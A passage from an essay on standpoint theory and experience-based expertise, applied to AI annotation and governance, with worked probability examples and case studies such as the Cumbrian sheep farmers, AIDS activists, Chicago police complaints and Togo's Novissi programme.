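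Wylie also points out that nobody can have all the virtues of good knowledge at once. Knowledge that describes one setting in detail usually applies less well across many, so an advantage on one question may not carry over to another. The claimant knows in detail how a move can look like fraud, but that doesn't help her judge whether the system really catches 80% of fraudulent claims, or whether another city's system makes the same mistake.

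Hekman complained that standpoint theorists never say why starting from women's lives should give a more objective account. Wylie answers that they can, but only case by case, by examining how reliable particular people are likely to be on a particular question, given how they came to know about it. She thinks nobody can settle this in advance. So the councillor who wants to believe the organiser because of his position has misread the theory, which instead gives her grounds for asking him how he knows.

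### Who decides that a group has achieved a standpoint

Collins wrote in 1986 that Black women have their own standpoint but may not see its outlines clearly, so Black women intellectuals should help clarify it. This is reasonable if living through something isn't always enough to understand it, but it also lets educated people tell a group what the group really thinks.

The philosopher Liam Kofi Bright objects to the achievement claim because, according to Milanovich, he fears that people with doctorates will count a standpoint as achieved when others come to agree with them. In *Duboisian leadership through standpoint epistemology*, Bright (2024) proposes deferring to a marginalised group's simple majority view on questions that matter to it, under conditions that he thinks real oppression often meets.

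He bases this partly on Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting on questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. If voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority vote of a larger group is more reliable than that of a smaller one. For example, if 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right, their majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority less reliable. The same 101 people with a 40% chance each would reach the right answer only about 2% of the time.

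Milanovich mainly disputes the condition that each member is more likely than not to be right. Marginalised people hear the same propaganda and misinformation as everyone else, and some of it is about them. If most of them believe it, counting their votes only confirms the error. Milanovich prefers to keep the achievement claim and treat any standpoint as open to revision, especially when it doesn't match what members of the group have experienced. This reduces Bright's worry but doesn't remove it, because somebody still has to judge whether the standpoint matches that experience.

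Some defenders also use "standpoint" to mean something slightly different from what a council needs. *Standpoint Then and Now* describes a reading, close to the theory's Marxist origins, on which a standpoint is a set of beliefs and skills that helps a group understand and improve its situation. Collins said in a 1997 comment, quoted by Hester, that the privilege people grant to a standpoint depends less on its truth than on the group's power to make it prevail. This may be correct as an account of politics, but a belief can help a group campaign without being accurate, and the council needs to know whether honest people are withdrawing their claims.

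### Why a demographic label does not deliver a standpoint

AI developers face a version of this problem whenever they hire annotators to label the examples a system learns from. A company building a filter for hate speech may ask several annotators about each post and keep the majority's answer. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* that this can discard the answers of the people who know most. They cite earlier studies of systems that wrongly marked posts in African American English as toxic and failed to recognise homophobic posts as hate speech.

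Fazelpour and Fleisher, who accept all three claims of standpoint theory, explain why recruiting more annotators from the group under attack may not solve this problem. Members of the group are more likely than others to have worked out a standpoint on hate speech, but membership does not guarantee it. A gay man who has never spent time where people use a particular code may not recognise it. Fazelpour and Fleisher think an outsider could learn to recognise it, but only by joining in the group's own thinking about its situation. A company that recruits annotators by group membership therefore risks wrongly believing that it has the knowledge it wanted.

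They recommend partnerships with community leaders, advocacy groups and civil society organisations, whose members are more likely to have done this collective work, though this leaves much of the choice to spokespeople. Their paper is a philosophical argument based on other people's research, so it gives reasons to expect labels to be a poor guide but doesn't measure how poor they are.

### Nine annotators and a coded slur

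An invented example shows how much it matters to know who has the advantage. Nine annotators independently judge a post containing a coded slur, an ordinary word that some users have given an insulting meaning. Three have relevant experience, and each of them recognises the slur with probability 0.9. Each of the other six recognises it with probability 0.3.

The company needs five votes out of nine to mark the post as hateful. Even if all three experienced annotators recognise the slur, they need at least two of the other six to agree, which happens only 58% of the time. Adding the cases in which one or more of the three miss it, the majority of nine gets the post right about 49% of the time. If the company asked only the three and took their majority, it would be right about 97% of the time:

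0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

Recruiting people only for their group membership can make the whole panel's vote less accurate. Suppose the company adds six more people from the targeted group who don't know the code and who also recognise it with probability 0.3. The panel now has fifteen members and looks much more inclusive, but its majority is right only about 23% of the time.

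The 97% figure assumes that the advantage is real and that the company knows who has it. The table shows what happens when either assumption is false. In each row, the company has picked three annotators as the experienced ones.

| Who really recognises the slur | Majority of all nine is right | Majority of the chosen three is right |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen three (0.9 each); the other six do not (0.3 each) | 49% | 97% |
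| Three of the other six (0.9 each); everyone else does not (0.3 each) | 49% | 22% |
| All of the other six (0.9 each); the chosen three do not (0.3 each) | 95% | 22% |

In the middle row, the advantage is real, but the company has chosen the wrong people, and deferring to them is much worse than an ordinary vote. In the bottom row, the company is wrong about which group has the advantage. An ordinary vote would nearly always have been right, and deferring loses that accuracy.

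The example also covers only posts that contain the slur. Suppose 20 posts in 1,000 contain it, and each experienced annotator wrongly sees it in a harmless post with probability 0.2. A majority of the three would then catch about 19 of the 20 slurs but wrongly mark about 102 harmless posts. Someone who rarely misses an insult may still often see one where there is none. The 97% figure also depends on the annotators making independent errors. If all three learned the code from the same list and always gave the same answer, the figure would fall to 90%, the same as for one annotator.

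Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest finding out who knows what by asking annotators for their reasons and letting them see one another's. An annotator who can say which forum uses the word, and show how people there use it, gives the other eight something to check. She may change their minds, which she can't do if they all work alone and the company only counts votes.

The company could also test its annotators on posts whose meaning it already knows, as long as it didn't learn the meaning from a majority vote. On posts that contain the slur, each of the six inexperienced annotators would agree with the majority of nine about 65% of the time, and each of the three who know the code only about 54%. If the company scored annotators by agreement with the majority, it would rank those three lowest.

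## Kinds of expertise, and whether activists have them

People usually identify experts by their track record or their credentials. A company that scores annotators by their agreement with the majority is judging them by track record. Credentials wouldn't help the company either, because no university degree certifies that someone can recognize coded slurs.

### Credentials, track records and experience

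The council can confirm in minutes that the statistician at the benefits hearing has a doctorate. But a degree shows only that its holder once met the examiners' standard, and it doesn't identify the leading specialists even within science. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, point out that the dozen or so scientists at the centre of a technical dispute usually have the same qualifications as thousands of colleagues who take no part in it. The scientists at the centre differ in experience, because they have done the relevant experiments and spent years arguing with the others who do them.

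A track record is closer to what people want from an expert, but nobody can compile one without knowing the right answers. Historians can see who the experts were once a dispute is over, but politicians usually have to choose their advisers while it is still going on.

The sociologists Collins and Evans propose looking at what people have experience of and what it enables them to do. They start from their own work. A sociologist who studies physicists begins with no expertise in physics. After enough conversation, he may acquire interactional expertise, which lets him discuss the field competently with physicists, though he still can't do physics himself. People who can do the work of a field and add to it have contributory expertise.

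Both kinds of expertise depend on experience, and neither requires a certificate. Collins and Evans call people with specialist ability but no certificate "experience-based experts". They reject the common phrase "lay expert" because a layperson is by definition not an expert.

They don't think experience is enough by itself. Someone can have decades of experience of lying in bed without being an expert at it, because anyone could do it equally well on the first attempt. Drawing up a horoscope does take practice, but they exclude astrologers because astrology isn't continuous with the sciences that bear on public decisions. They admit they have very little to say about how to draw this line. This gap matters because people who disagree about who is an expert often disagree about which fields count.

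Collins and Evans also describe a more modest ability that they call discrimination, which means judging a claim by its source. A person who can't follow the science may still know that the speaker has been wrong before or has something to gain. People who have dealt with the same office for years can become very good at judging its claims this way.

At the benefits hearing, the engineer has contributory expertise in building scoring systems but none in how people live on benefits. The organiser has expertise in getting people through a claim. The claimant knows something important about her own case, but Collins and Evans would probably not consider one flag enough to make her an expert. To have lived-experience expertise, she would need to have tested what she learned against other claimants' experience.

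### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

The standard example of experience-based expertise comes from the hill farms of Cumbria, in north-west England. After the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium onto the British uplands. Nisbet (2026) reports in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* that on 13 May the Ministry of Agriculture found Cumbrian lamb with 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram, above the limit of 1,000. On 20 June, after weeks of assurances that there was no risk to health, the ministry banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the worst-affected areas for three weeks (Nisbet, 2026).

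Scientists based the three weeks on what they knew about lambs and soil. A lamb gets rid of half its caesium about every 12 days, so about 30% remains after 21 days (0.5 to the power of 21/12). Even a lamb at 3,300 becquerels per kilogram would fall just below the limit in that time if it took in no more caesium. Government scientists expected the soil to lock the caesium away from new grass, as it does in the lowland clays that researchers had studied. But upland soils are mostly acid and rich in organic matter, and caesium in them stays available to plants for years. *Radiocaesium*, a summary by Britain's Macaulay Institute, gives the same explanation for the failed prediction.

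On 24 July the ministry made the ban indefinite. The restrictions at first covered about 9,000 farms and more than 4 million sheep across the United Kingdom, and the last ended in June 2012, after 26 years.

In the late 1980s the sociologist Brian Wynne and his colleagues interviewed Cumbrian farmers whom officials had told to keep their lambs until caesium levels dropped. A hill farm has too little good grass for that. Lambs normally come down from the fell, fatten for about three weeks on better pasture, and go to slaughter. If they are kept longer, they lose condition and value, and their sale is the farm's only significant income of the year. Farmers decided when to sell by weighing prices, the state of the pasture, disease, the health of the ewes and their own need for cash. They had learned to do this from the previous generation, and it was not written down for officials to look up.

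Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) explains why the farmers stopped believing the scientists. It argues that people's trust in scientific advice depends on the social relationships and identities they feel it affects. Hill farmers were used to uncertainty, and they distrusted officials who never expressed any. Collins and Pinch (2014), in *The science of the lambs*, quote a local farmers' union representative: "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!" The farmers also lived near the Sellafield nuclear site, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Nobody had measured radioactivity in the nearby hills before Chernobyl, so some farmers wondered whether the caesium was really from Sellafield.

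Collins and Evans conclude that two groups of specialists met in Cumbria, only one of them certified. This seems right, but it is easy to overstate what the farmers knew. The forecast failed because of soil chemistry, and Nisbet doesn't suggest that farmers knew how caesium behaves in peat. They did know how sheep graze and what a ban does to a hill farm. If officials had consulted them in June 1986, the ban would probably have been more workable but still based on the same mistake about how long it would last.

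The evidence is also one-sided. In *Virtual diversity*, Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2024) observe that Wynne reported no interviews with the ministry's scientists. They suspect the scientists could have learned what they needed quite easily, since it may have been little more than how sheep behave and how a hill farm makes money.

The farmers' knowledge did count later. They helped the teams who measured their sheep and discussed the readings with them. In 1997 radiation specialists asked farmers, conservation bodies and others about alternatives to the controls, such as giving the sheep a substance that reduces their uptake of caesium. These groups rejected many of the proposals, some because they would have harmed the landscape or the lamb's natural image. But the controls ended because of a calculation that experience with sheep could not have supplied. Specialists calculated that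 people who ate the lamb received a radiation dose of at most 0.21 millisieverts a year, against a reference level of 1, and the Food Standards Agency concluded that the controls did nothing useful to reduce it further.

### How far expert status should spread

Cases like this one had persuaded many sociologists that certified scientists should not have a monopoly on technical advice. Collins and Evans agreed, but they thought their colleagues had not explained how far beyond scientists expertise extends. They called this the problem of extension and answered it by limiting expertise to people with relevant experience. By that standard, the hill farmer counts as an expert, while an eminent physicist who has never worked on fallout is a member of the public on this question.

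Collins and Evans separate expertise from having a stake by imagining that London financiers buy the Cumbrian farms just before the accident and keep the farmers on as managers. The financiers have the rights of owners, but the farmers still have all the knowledge. The example closely matches the distinction between the justice reason and the knowledge reason for hearing people. Collins and Evans add that people with a stake can vote, answer a survey or send a solicitor, but nobody can exercise a skill on someone else's behalf.

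Wynne and the science and technology scholar Sheila Jasanoff both replied the following year, Jasanoff in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003). They objected that this scheme takes for granted who frames the question. Someone has to decide what people's experience should be relevant to before anyone can sort them by its relevance.

The later history of the sheep controls supports them. For more than twenty years, officials asked whether each sheep was above 1,000 becquerels per kilogram, a limit which Nisbet says they had "retained without question". Once the Food Standards Agency asked how much radiation a person would actually receive from eating the meat, the controls ended within about two years. Changing the question mattered more than any new fact about sheep, but the change came from radiation specialists and a government agency, so the case doesn't show that the public would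 have framed the problem better.

Collins and Evans could reply that choosing the question is a political matter, in which everyone should have a say. That works in principle, but in practice the choice often looks technical, as the limit of 1,000 did, and few people notice that anyone has made it. The engineer is the obvious expert on whether the system catches fraud, and the organiser is the obvious expert on why people abandon their claims. Whoever writes the council's agenda has therefore largely settled who is qualified to speak by the time councillors discuss it.

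### The AIDS activists

American AIDS activists had a great deal of effect on official science, whereas the Cumbrian farmers had little at first. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) explains how. In the mid-1980s the activists campaigned for the government to approve new drugs faster. They soon realised that faster approval was no use if there were few drugs to approve, so they turned to the clinical trials in which researchers test drugs on patients. More than 1,000 people demonstrated at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1988, and as many demonstrated at the National Institutes of Health, which ran the public trials, in 1990.

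Demonstrations got the officials' attention, but activists had to learn the science to discuss the design of a trial. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film, was writing film scripts when he joined the protest group ACT UP. He stayed up one night listing the scientific words he didn't know, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other members. The virologist Douglas Richman recalled that if a medical student had given a lecture like Harrington's first one to the government's trial researchers, he would have punished the student. He later considered Harrington a sophisticated and important contributor. Brenda Lein, an activist in San Francisco, took home a foot-high stack of papers about one drug and didn't understand a word. After about ten readings, she decided that medicine, like surfing, was a subculture with its own slang.

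The activists' most important argument was about "clean data", for which researchers wanted the patients in a trial to be as alike as possible and to take no other medicines. Terry Sutton, who was at risk of going blind from an infection, couldn't join a trial because he had already tried another drug for it. His roommate was putting off treatment to stay eligible. Activists also knew that some patients lied to get into trials and that others secretly took extra medicines once they were in.

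In an invented example, a drug cuts deaths from 40 in 100 patients to 20. If 30 of every 100 patients in the comparison group secretly obtain the drug, deaths in that group fall to 34 (0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 20). The measured benefit shrinks from 20 deaths prevented to 14, and researchers need about twice as many patients to detect it as reliably. Strict rules that drive patients to cheat can therefore produce worse data than looser rules would.

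Some scientists already wanted looser rules. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a professor at Yale, contrasted "fastidious" trials, which use uniform groups of patients, with "pragmatic" trials, which include the mixed patients doctors actually treat. John James, a former computer programmer who edited the newsletter *AIDS Treatment News*, came across the distinction in a book and passed it on to his readers. With allies among biostatisticians and ethicists, the activists won broader entry criteria, more varied participants and permission for patients to take other medicines. They also became voting members of the committees that oversaw AIDS drug development. According to *AIDS and Objectivity*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology* of Epstein's later book, the conflicts over AIDS drugs fundamentally transformed the FDA.

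It is hard to say how much of this influence came from knowledge. Collins and colleagues think the activists would have failed if they hadn't learned enough to propose workable trials of their own. Epstein gives more weight to power, including the activists' influence over whether patients enrolled in trials and followed the rules, which researchers needed them to do. Knowledge and power were probably both necessary.

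The activists who changed the trials had learned the science first, so the case is weak evidence that testimony alone can change a technical field. But they also contributed knowledge of how people behave when a trial is their only way to get a drug, which they had because of their position and not because of the science.

Learning the science set some activists apart from the rest of the movement, and Epstein describes a divide between "lay expert" and "lay lay" activists. The leading activists were mostly white, middle-class, well-educated men. One woman who later went to medical school told him that she had represented activists, who were only a subset of people with AIDS. Some leaders also came to support the stricter trials they had once opposed, and their critics thought they had been swayed by the prestige of science. Epstein found little or no evidence that they had been co-opted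 in any fundamental way. They also had a good reason to change their minds, since several years of less rigorous argument had not settled which drugs worked.

### Two different wrongs

Collins and colleagues use these cases and others to distinguish the wrong of leaving out a social group from the wrong of discounting expertise that exists. They consider the fairness argument for a more diverse science indisputable, but they think diversity only sometimes improves knowledge.

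| Case | Was a group treated unjustly? | Did scientists discount knowledge they needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Rosalind Franklin and the structure of DNA, on the usual account, which some historians now dispute | Yes. Crick and Watson used her results without proper credit | No. They used her results because they knew how good they were |
| Early research on apes and monkeys | Yes. Men dominated the field | Yes. They concentrated on male aggression and neglected what females did |
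| Cumbrian sheep farmers | Yes, through class prejudice | Yes |
| The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism | No, though campaigners believed so | No. The evidence was already against the claim |

A remedy for one wrong may do nothing about the other. If Britain had recruited its scientists from every occupation in exact proportion, the team sent to Cumbria would still almost certainly not have included a sheep farmer, because there are so few of them. Recruiting women improved the study of apes and monkeys, but Collins and colleagues think this was unusual, because half the population could supply the missing perspective.

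Their remedy for discounted expertise is "virtual diversity", in which scientists acquire interactional expertise from people with relevant experience. In the Brazilian fishing village of Siribinha, researchers who spent time with the fishers learned that the official closed season didn't match the local spawning period. Changing the dates helped both the fishers and the fish, without requiring anyone to train as a biologist.

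Virtual diversity is a sensible way to collect knowledge, but it relies on scientists to notice that they need that knowledge. In Cumbria, it would have depended on the same scientists who didn't ask the farmers. Collins and colleagues also warn of a "lite" version, in which a researcher has a few conversations and then speaks with authority on a community's behalf. Even when scientists do it well, virtual diversity is a form of proxy participation, so it gives the fishers no say over the closed season.

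### Whether activists are experts

Many activists are not themselves affected, and many affected people are not activists, so activists' claim to expertise needs an argument of its own.

1. Activists hear from many people, so they can notice patterns that are invisible from a single case.
2. They investigate by reading research, obtaining records and comparing what different people were told.
3. They persist for years, so they remember what an institution promised and what it did.
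4. So activists can have specialist experience that most officials, and most affected people, lack.

The third premise is easy to underrate. Nisbet complains that the British authorities waited too many years between attempts to consult the sheep farmers. The farmers' union stayed active throughout and won compensation for the lower prices of marked sheep and the time farmers lost to monitoring.

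The conclusion holds only for activists who have done these things, since a person can attend protests for ten years without investigating anything. Collins and Evans's account gives no reason to treat activists who have done them differently from other experience-based experts.

The main objection is that advocates select their evidence, because they want a particular result and are unlikely to publicise cases that count against it. The campaign against the MMR vaccine shows that a movement can pool cases, read research and persist for years and still be wrong, with serious consequences. In 1998 a doctor, Andrew Wakefield, published an article in *The Lancet* and publicised the idea that the vaccine could cause autism. Many parents had seen their children's autism appear soon after the injection, and their reports of the timing were often true. But autism tends to become noticeable at about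 the age when children have the vaccine, so many such cases would occur by coincidence. Enough parents refused the vaccine to cause repeated measles outbreaks.

Selection can mislead the organiser even if he reports everything he heard accurately. Suppose that 100 of the 970 honest people whom the city's system flagged gave up. If 30 of those 100 went to the organiser for help, and so did 30 of the other 870, then half of the 60 people he met had given up, compared with about one in ten of all 970.

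Defenders of activists reply that everyone at the hearing has interests. The engineer's employer wants to sell the system, and the statistician may depend on research grants from the city. Wakefield was a credentialed doctor writing in a leading journal, and his financial interest in the claim came out only later. So the council should require all witnesses to disclose their interests, and it should check what each of them says.

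This is a good answer to anyone who would exclude only the advocates, though it does less to show that their evidence is sound. The council can learn from a disclosure that a figure may be biased, but not by how much, and the organiser's figure would be just as wrong if he had declared all his interests.

Checking what each side says does more, but applying the same rule to both may favour the vendor in practice. The city holds the records of withdrawn claims, so it can test what the organiser says. It can test the vendor's figures only if the vendor lets an outsider examine the system. The vendor can also pay for a study in its own support, which a claimants' group usually can't afford. A council that took the reply seriously would have to pay for checks on both sides and make access to the system a condition of the contract.

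The reply also can't guarantee that everyone will be equally reliable. A campaigner who talks only to supporters doesn't face rivals eager to find mistakes, as scientists in a live dispute do. Harrington became more reliable partly because he kept presenting his ideas to researchers who knew more virology than he did. A vendor's engineer who presents only to customers may need similar scrutiny.

### The case for leaving technical oversight to experts

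The strongest case for expert-led oversight is narrow. It is that untrained people can't judge the answers to some questions about a complex system, and that mistakes about those questions do serious harm. This can be true even if experts aren't wise or unselfish.

Collins and Evans give the example of Britain's electricity board, which in July 1984 crashed a train at high speed into a flask of the kind that carried spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived, and the board's chairman told television viewers that if this didn't convince people, nothing would. Other experts pointed out what hardly any viewer could have known, that the board had taken the wheels off the wagon under the flask and removed the rails beyond the point of impact. The wheels could have dug into the ground and made the impact worse, and a rail could have pierced the flask.

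In December of that year, American agencies crashed a remote-controlled airliner to test a fuel meant to reduce fires. Viewers saw a huge blaze, and newspapers declared the fuel a failure. Specialists knew the crash had been more severe than planned and thought some passengers could have escaped.

In both cases, inviting the public to judge gave power to whoever staged the event, or left the verdict to chance. The electricity board used its audience to end a debate that experts would have continued, although people usually expect wider participation to restrain powerful organisations. A vendor could do much the same by demonstrating its fraud score to councillors on a few well-chosen claims.

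Educated outsiders can also mistake a settled dispute for an open one. President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa refused to distribute drugs against HIV because he had read that they were unsafe and ineffective. He could find scientists making these claims on the internet, but a specialist would have known that they could no longer publish them in regular journals. According to Collins and colleagues, the drugs could have protected babies who were born with HIV. Mbeki had his parliament's support, so election did not prevent the error.

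Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, adds that AI develops faster than the public can deliberate, and that scientists establish what is true by testing, which a vote can't replace. Her example is the COVID-19 pandemic, when epidemiologists' advice on lockdowns took precedence over public opinion. This example is weaker than the fuel flask, because epidemiologists' training didn't equip them to judge how much lost schooling was justified to prevent an infection.

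Ter-Minassian prefers to combine experts with public deliberation, because many decisions about AI concern its effects on society and need less technical knowledge than people assume. She cites France's Citizens' Convention on Climate, in which 150 people chosen by lot worked with experts and produced 149 proposals. This shows that ordinary people will do the work, but not how good their proposals were. The government weakened several of the main ones.

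The argument for expert oversight is sound for questions like the one about the flask, but it gives AI engineers in general no special authority. For Collins and Evans, an engineer who has never worked on benefits is a layperson about benefits. They would also have included experts from environmental groups among the judges of the flask, since insiders alone might not have mentioned the wheels.

Oduro and Kneese, in *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, argue for adding a different group, social scientists and humanities scholars. They cite official investigations of two self-driving vehicle crashes. The vehicles had suitable safety features, but the human operators rarely used them or hesitated to, which a purely technical test could easily have missed. Oduro and Kneese want governments to hire people who study such behaviour and can mediate between engineers and the public. Their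 proposal would probably catch more failures, but affected people might still depend on professionals to pass on what they know.

### Whom machine-learning researchers call experts

Researchers who build AI systems often rely on experts without saying what makes them experts. In *What Makes An Expert?*, Díaz and Smith (2024) reviewed 112 papers about building machine-learning systems. They searched a large computer science bibliography for titles containing phrases such as "domain expert" and "non-expert", then recorded how each paper defined the term and what the people it described had done.

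Fifty-one of the papers gave no explicit criteria for expertise. Díaz and Smith could sometimes work out what the researchers had meant, as in one paper whose "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate, but for 29 papers they found no obvious definition. Where researchers did name a basis for expertise, it was usually education or profession, which appeared in 42 papers. Fewer papers used time spent doing the work, and researchers rarely looked for knowledge from outside formal education and professional certification.

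The recognised experts had little influence either. They mostly labelled data, supplied facts or checked results. Díaz and Smith found only four instances in which experts helped to decide what a system should predict and how people should use it. Experts took part in more than one phase of the work in just 18 papers. Wynne and Jasanoff's point about framing therefore applies to doctors and engineers too, since even credentialed experts may join only after someone else has chosen the question.

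The review covers only English-language papers with one of the search phrases in the title, and Díaz and Smith call it a snapshot. Papers that mention experts only in passing may define them even less often, or may describe the same people more precisely without calling them experts.

Díaz and Smith recommend that researchers state what kind of expertise they wanted, whose they used and why. This would take little effort. If a paper says that its experts were three graduate students and an undergraduate, instead of just calling them "experts", readers can decide how far to trust their answers.

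## What affected people have added to the study of AI systems

Matias and Price (2025), in *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, argue that affected people can often improve research on AI systems. Nathan Matias founded the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, and Megan Price directs the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit that uses statistics to document human rights violations. They describe five parts of an evaluation where the public can help. Opponents can agree in advance on a test whose result they will all accept, which Matias and Price call equipoise. People can also help choose what to measure, explain why a system behaves as it does, draw inferences from the data and interpret the findings.

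Matias and Price base this on earlier research on participatory science and on projects they worked on. In HRDAG's *The Data are Clear* (2025), Price recalls that both kept meeting scientists who thought participation would make research worse, and that the two hoped to show the opposite. The projects may still be as good as Matias and Price say, but they are not a random sample.

### An error in Chicago's police records

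When someone complains about a police officer in Chicago, the person who takes the complaint gives it one primary category, even if it contains several allegations. HRDAG's *Police Accountability in Chicago* gives the example of an officer who took a woman into a bathroom, forced her to remove her clothes and groped her. The complaint's official category was "improper search of person", so anyone who counted sexual assaults by category would have missed it.

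In 2020 a judge ordered the police to release the text of complaints, after a lawsuit by the Invisible Institute, a Chicago journalism organisation. According to the Invisible Institute's *Beneath the Surface Launches*, more than 200 volunteers met weekly for five months to read the documents, which contained 27,000 complaints from 2011 to 2015. The volunteers labelled more than 4,000 of these with every violation they noticed, and data scientists used the labels to train a model that sorted the rest. The results showed that the police had often understated what people reported. Some complaints that volunteers labelled as sexual assault or rape appeared in the official summaries as inappropriate searches.

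This is strong evidence that the official categories were misleading, because anyone can read a complaint and compare it with its category. It is weaker evidence that the research needed affected people, because the project changed both who read the complaints and how many labels each complaint could have. Law students with the same freedom to use several labels would surely also have recognised the groping as an assault. To separate the two effects, someone would have to give the same complaints and labels to readers with no connection to the communities involved.

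Local knowledge probably mattered more in deciding where to look. Trina Reynolds-Tyler, who led the project, grew up on Chicago's South Side and had worked there as a human rights organiser. In an interview quoted in Invisible Institute's *Beneath the Surface*, she says the team began with sexual violations because "we knew there would be instances of it". This fits Harding's claim that marginal lives provide the problems that research studies.

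Matias and Price see a similar risk of bad measurement in healthcare. HRDAG's *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability* explains that researchers who want to know whether AI improves patients' health may measure costs, which are easy to track. But costs also fall when people stop going to the doctor. If 100 of 1,000 equally costly patients stop going, spending drops by 10% although nobody is healthier. A health economist could give this warning without consulting patients, but patients can explain why they stayed away, which the economist would need to know to choose a better measure.

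Communities can also write the scoring criteria themselves. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), researchers worked with three communities on rubrics, or scoring guides, for judging AI-generated pictures of objects from their cultures. The researchers call the study exploratory and don't recommend any one method. They also leave open how to automate the scoring. A developer with millions of pictures can't ask a community about each one, but a program that applies the community's rubric may miss things that members would notice.

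### Questions that nobody had asked

The Chicago volunteers also noticed many complaints that police had not responded to missing-person reports. Reynolds-Tyler and the reporter Sarah Conway investigated. According to Online Journalism Awards' *Missing in Chicago*, they started with 54 complaints that the model had picked out, and substantiated nearly all the types of allegation in them. Detectives had closed several cases while the people were still missing, including those of two teenage girls who were later found murdered. The investigation won a Pulitzer Prize.

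It is easier to credit the volunteers with finding this pattern than with the corrected categories, because the police had held the same complaints for years, the project had set out to look for something else, and the reporters checked the pattern against other evidence.

In *AI From the Margins (AIM)* (2026), researchers in the Netherlands tried to draw out new questions by discussing healthcare before they mentioned AI. They reasoned that participants usually arrive after somebody has defined the problem. Thirteen women and non-binary people of colour took part, in groups of eight and five. Each group met four times at a community centre, for three to four hours. Participants first described their own experiences of healthcare and then wrote rules for how it should treat patients. At the third meeting they discussed whether AI should have any role, and at the fourth they met a total of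 five policy workers from their municipality.

One participant, who did not feel fully understood by a healthcare provider, asked how AI would do any better. This is a good question to ask before buying a medical chatbot, and someone testing its diagnoses might not think of it.

Participants found AI itself harder to discuss. One said, "It is hard to think about something I do not have knowledge about." The researcher leading the session then introduced a real system for predicting heart disease. This helped, but participants remained more hesitant than they had been about healthcare, and they often talked about a recent leak of cervical screening data instead.

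The fourth meeting was supposed to produce policy guidelines but produced none. Participants wanted to ask the policy workers why healthcare was failing them, and some of the policy workers were frustrated that participants knew so little about AI. The researchers count this as a result because it exposed the unequal power and knowledge in the room. They may be right, but if missing the goal counts as a result, it is hard to say what would count against the method. They say they were illustrating the method, not testing whether it works.

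### What villagers in Togo told researchers about privacy

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo's government launched Novissi, which sent money to very poor people through their mobile phones. A machine-learning system estimated who was poor from phone metadata, such as the number and location of calls but not their content. Researchers had written a good deal about the privacy risks of such data, but had seldom asked the people whose data it was.

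For *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024), Kahn, Pere and colleagues interviewed 124 people in rural villages between January 2021 and April 2023, including 32 whom they asked specifically about privacy. They call these people "experiential experts", people who live an experience or are close to someone who does, in contrast to domain experts such as legal scholars and data scientists.

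The domain experts had mostly written about surveillance, consent, and re-identification, which means matching supposedly anonymous records to the people they describe. The villagers worried mainly about shame, jealousy, and losing their autonomy if people near them learned what the data revealed. The two sets of concerns call for different protections. Encryption can stop a stranger from reading phone records, but it doesn't help a woman whose husband sees a payment message on the phone they share.

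Kahn and Kohli (2024), in *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)*, admit that "we initially got it wrong". They had asked villagers to imagine good and bad uses of phone data and often got blank stares. Some people in the early interviews thought that metadata included the content of their calls. People had a lot to say once the team used pictures and stories to explain the data and asked how they would feel if their spouse, household, village, the government or researchers saw it.

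The new questions may have influenced the finding, since people asked about a spouse will naturally talk about their spouse. But the wording probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the questions also mentioned the government and researchers, and even in the first interviews people had not seemed especially worried about distant, powerful organisations. A more serious limit is that people who have just learned what metadata is can't judge how easily a technician could re-identify them, so their lack of worry isn't evidence that the risk is small. Some of the researchers had also helped the government run Novissi, which may have discouraged people from criticising it.

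Kahn and Kohli don't say that either group was right. They compare the situation to designing an aeroplane, where passengers should have a say about comfort and engineers about the strength of the structure, but not the other way round. The comparison works less well when one group's remedy causes the other group's problem. Asking for consent for Novissi at a public village meeting, for instance, might satisfy a lawyer but embarrass everyone who attended.

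The villagers contributed information that no database held, and Mushkani's project in Montréal collected such information on a larger scale. Over two years, Mushkani ran six workshops in which 28 people listed 634 concepts that described inclusive public spaces. The project used another workshop and 34 interviews to reduce these to 35 criteria and then to six, and eventually collected 35,510 usable annotations of AI-generated pictures. Some reduction was necessary because nobody could have annotated pictures against 634 concepts, but a concept that mattered a great deal to two or three people would probably have been dropped.

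### What researchers have to learn

Participants in the Netherlands and Togo struggled with questions about AI or data but spoke confidently about their own lives. A common response is to teach the public about AI first. Annand, Garasto and Groves (2026) argue in *Public say vs. public sway* that developers and researchers have just as much to learn. They call the missing skill "lived experience literacy", the ability to recognise lived experience as expertise and to design a process that both asks for it and acts on it.

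Annand and colleagues argue that developers need to be able to notice their own assumptions and their employers' commercial ones, share decisions, and treat a refusal as information about the system. They suggest teaching engineering students social science research methods, rewarding staff for time spent building relationships, and funding projects that may end in a decision not to deploy anything.

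One example is Samaritans Radar, a plug-in from a British suicide-prevention charity that tried to detect suicidal feelings in people's Twitter posts. The charity closed it permanently after criticism from campaigners, researchers and people with experience of mental health services, and said it had learned that it must consult more widely. The case shows that objections can reveal a bad fit between a system and the people it is meant to help. Because several groups objected, we can't tell from this case whether lived experience made the difference.

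*Public say vs. public sway* is a commentary and presents no new data on whether developers who have this competence build better systems. The Togo interviews support a smaller part of the argument. The villagers said far more once the researchers had changed their questions and explained the data, so the first interviews alone would have wrongly suggested that the villagers had nothing to contribute.

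### Advisers who changed the reading of a result

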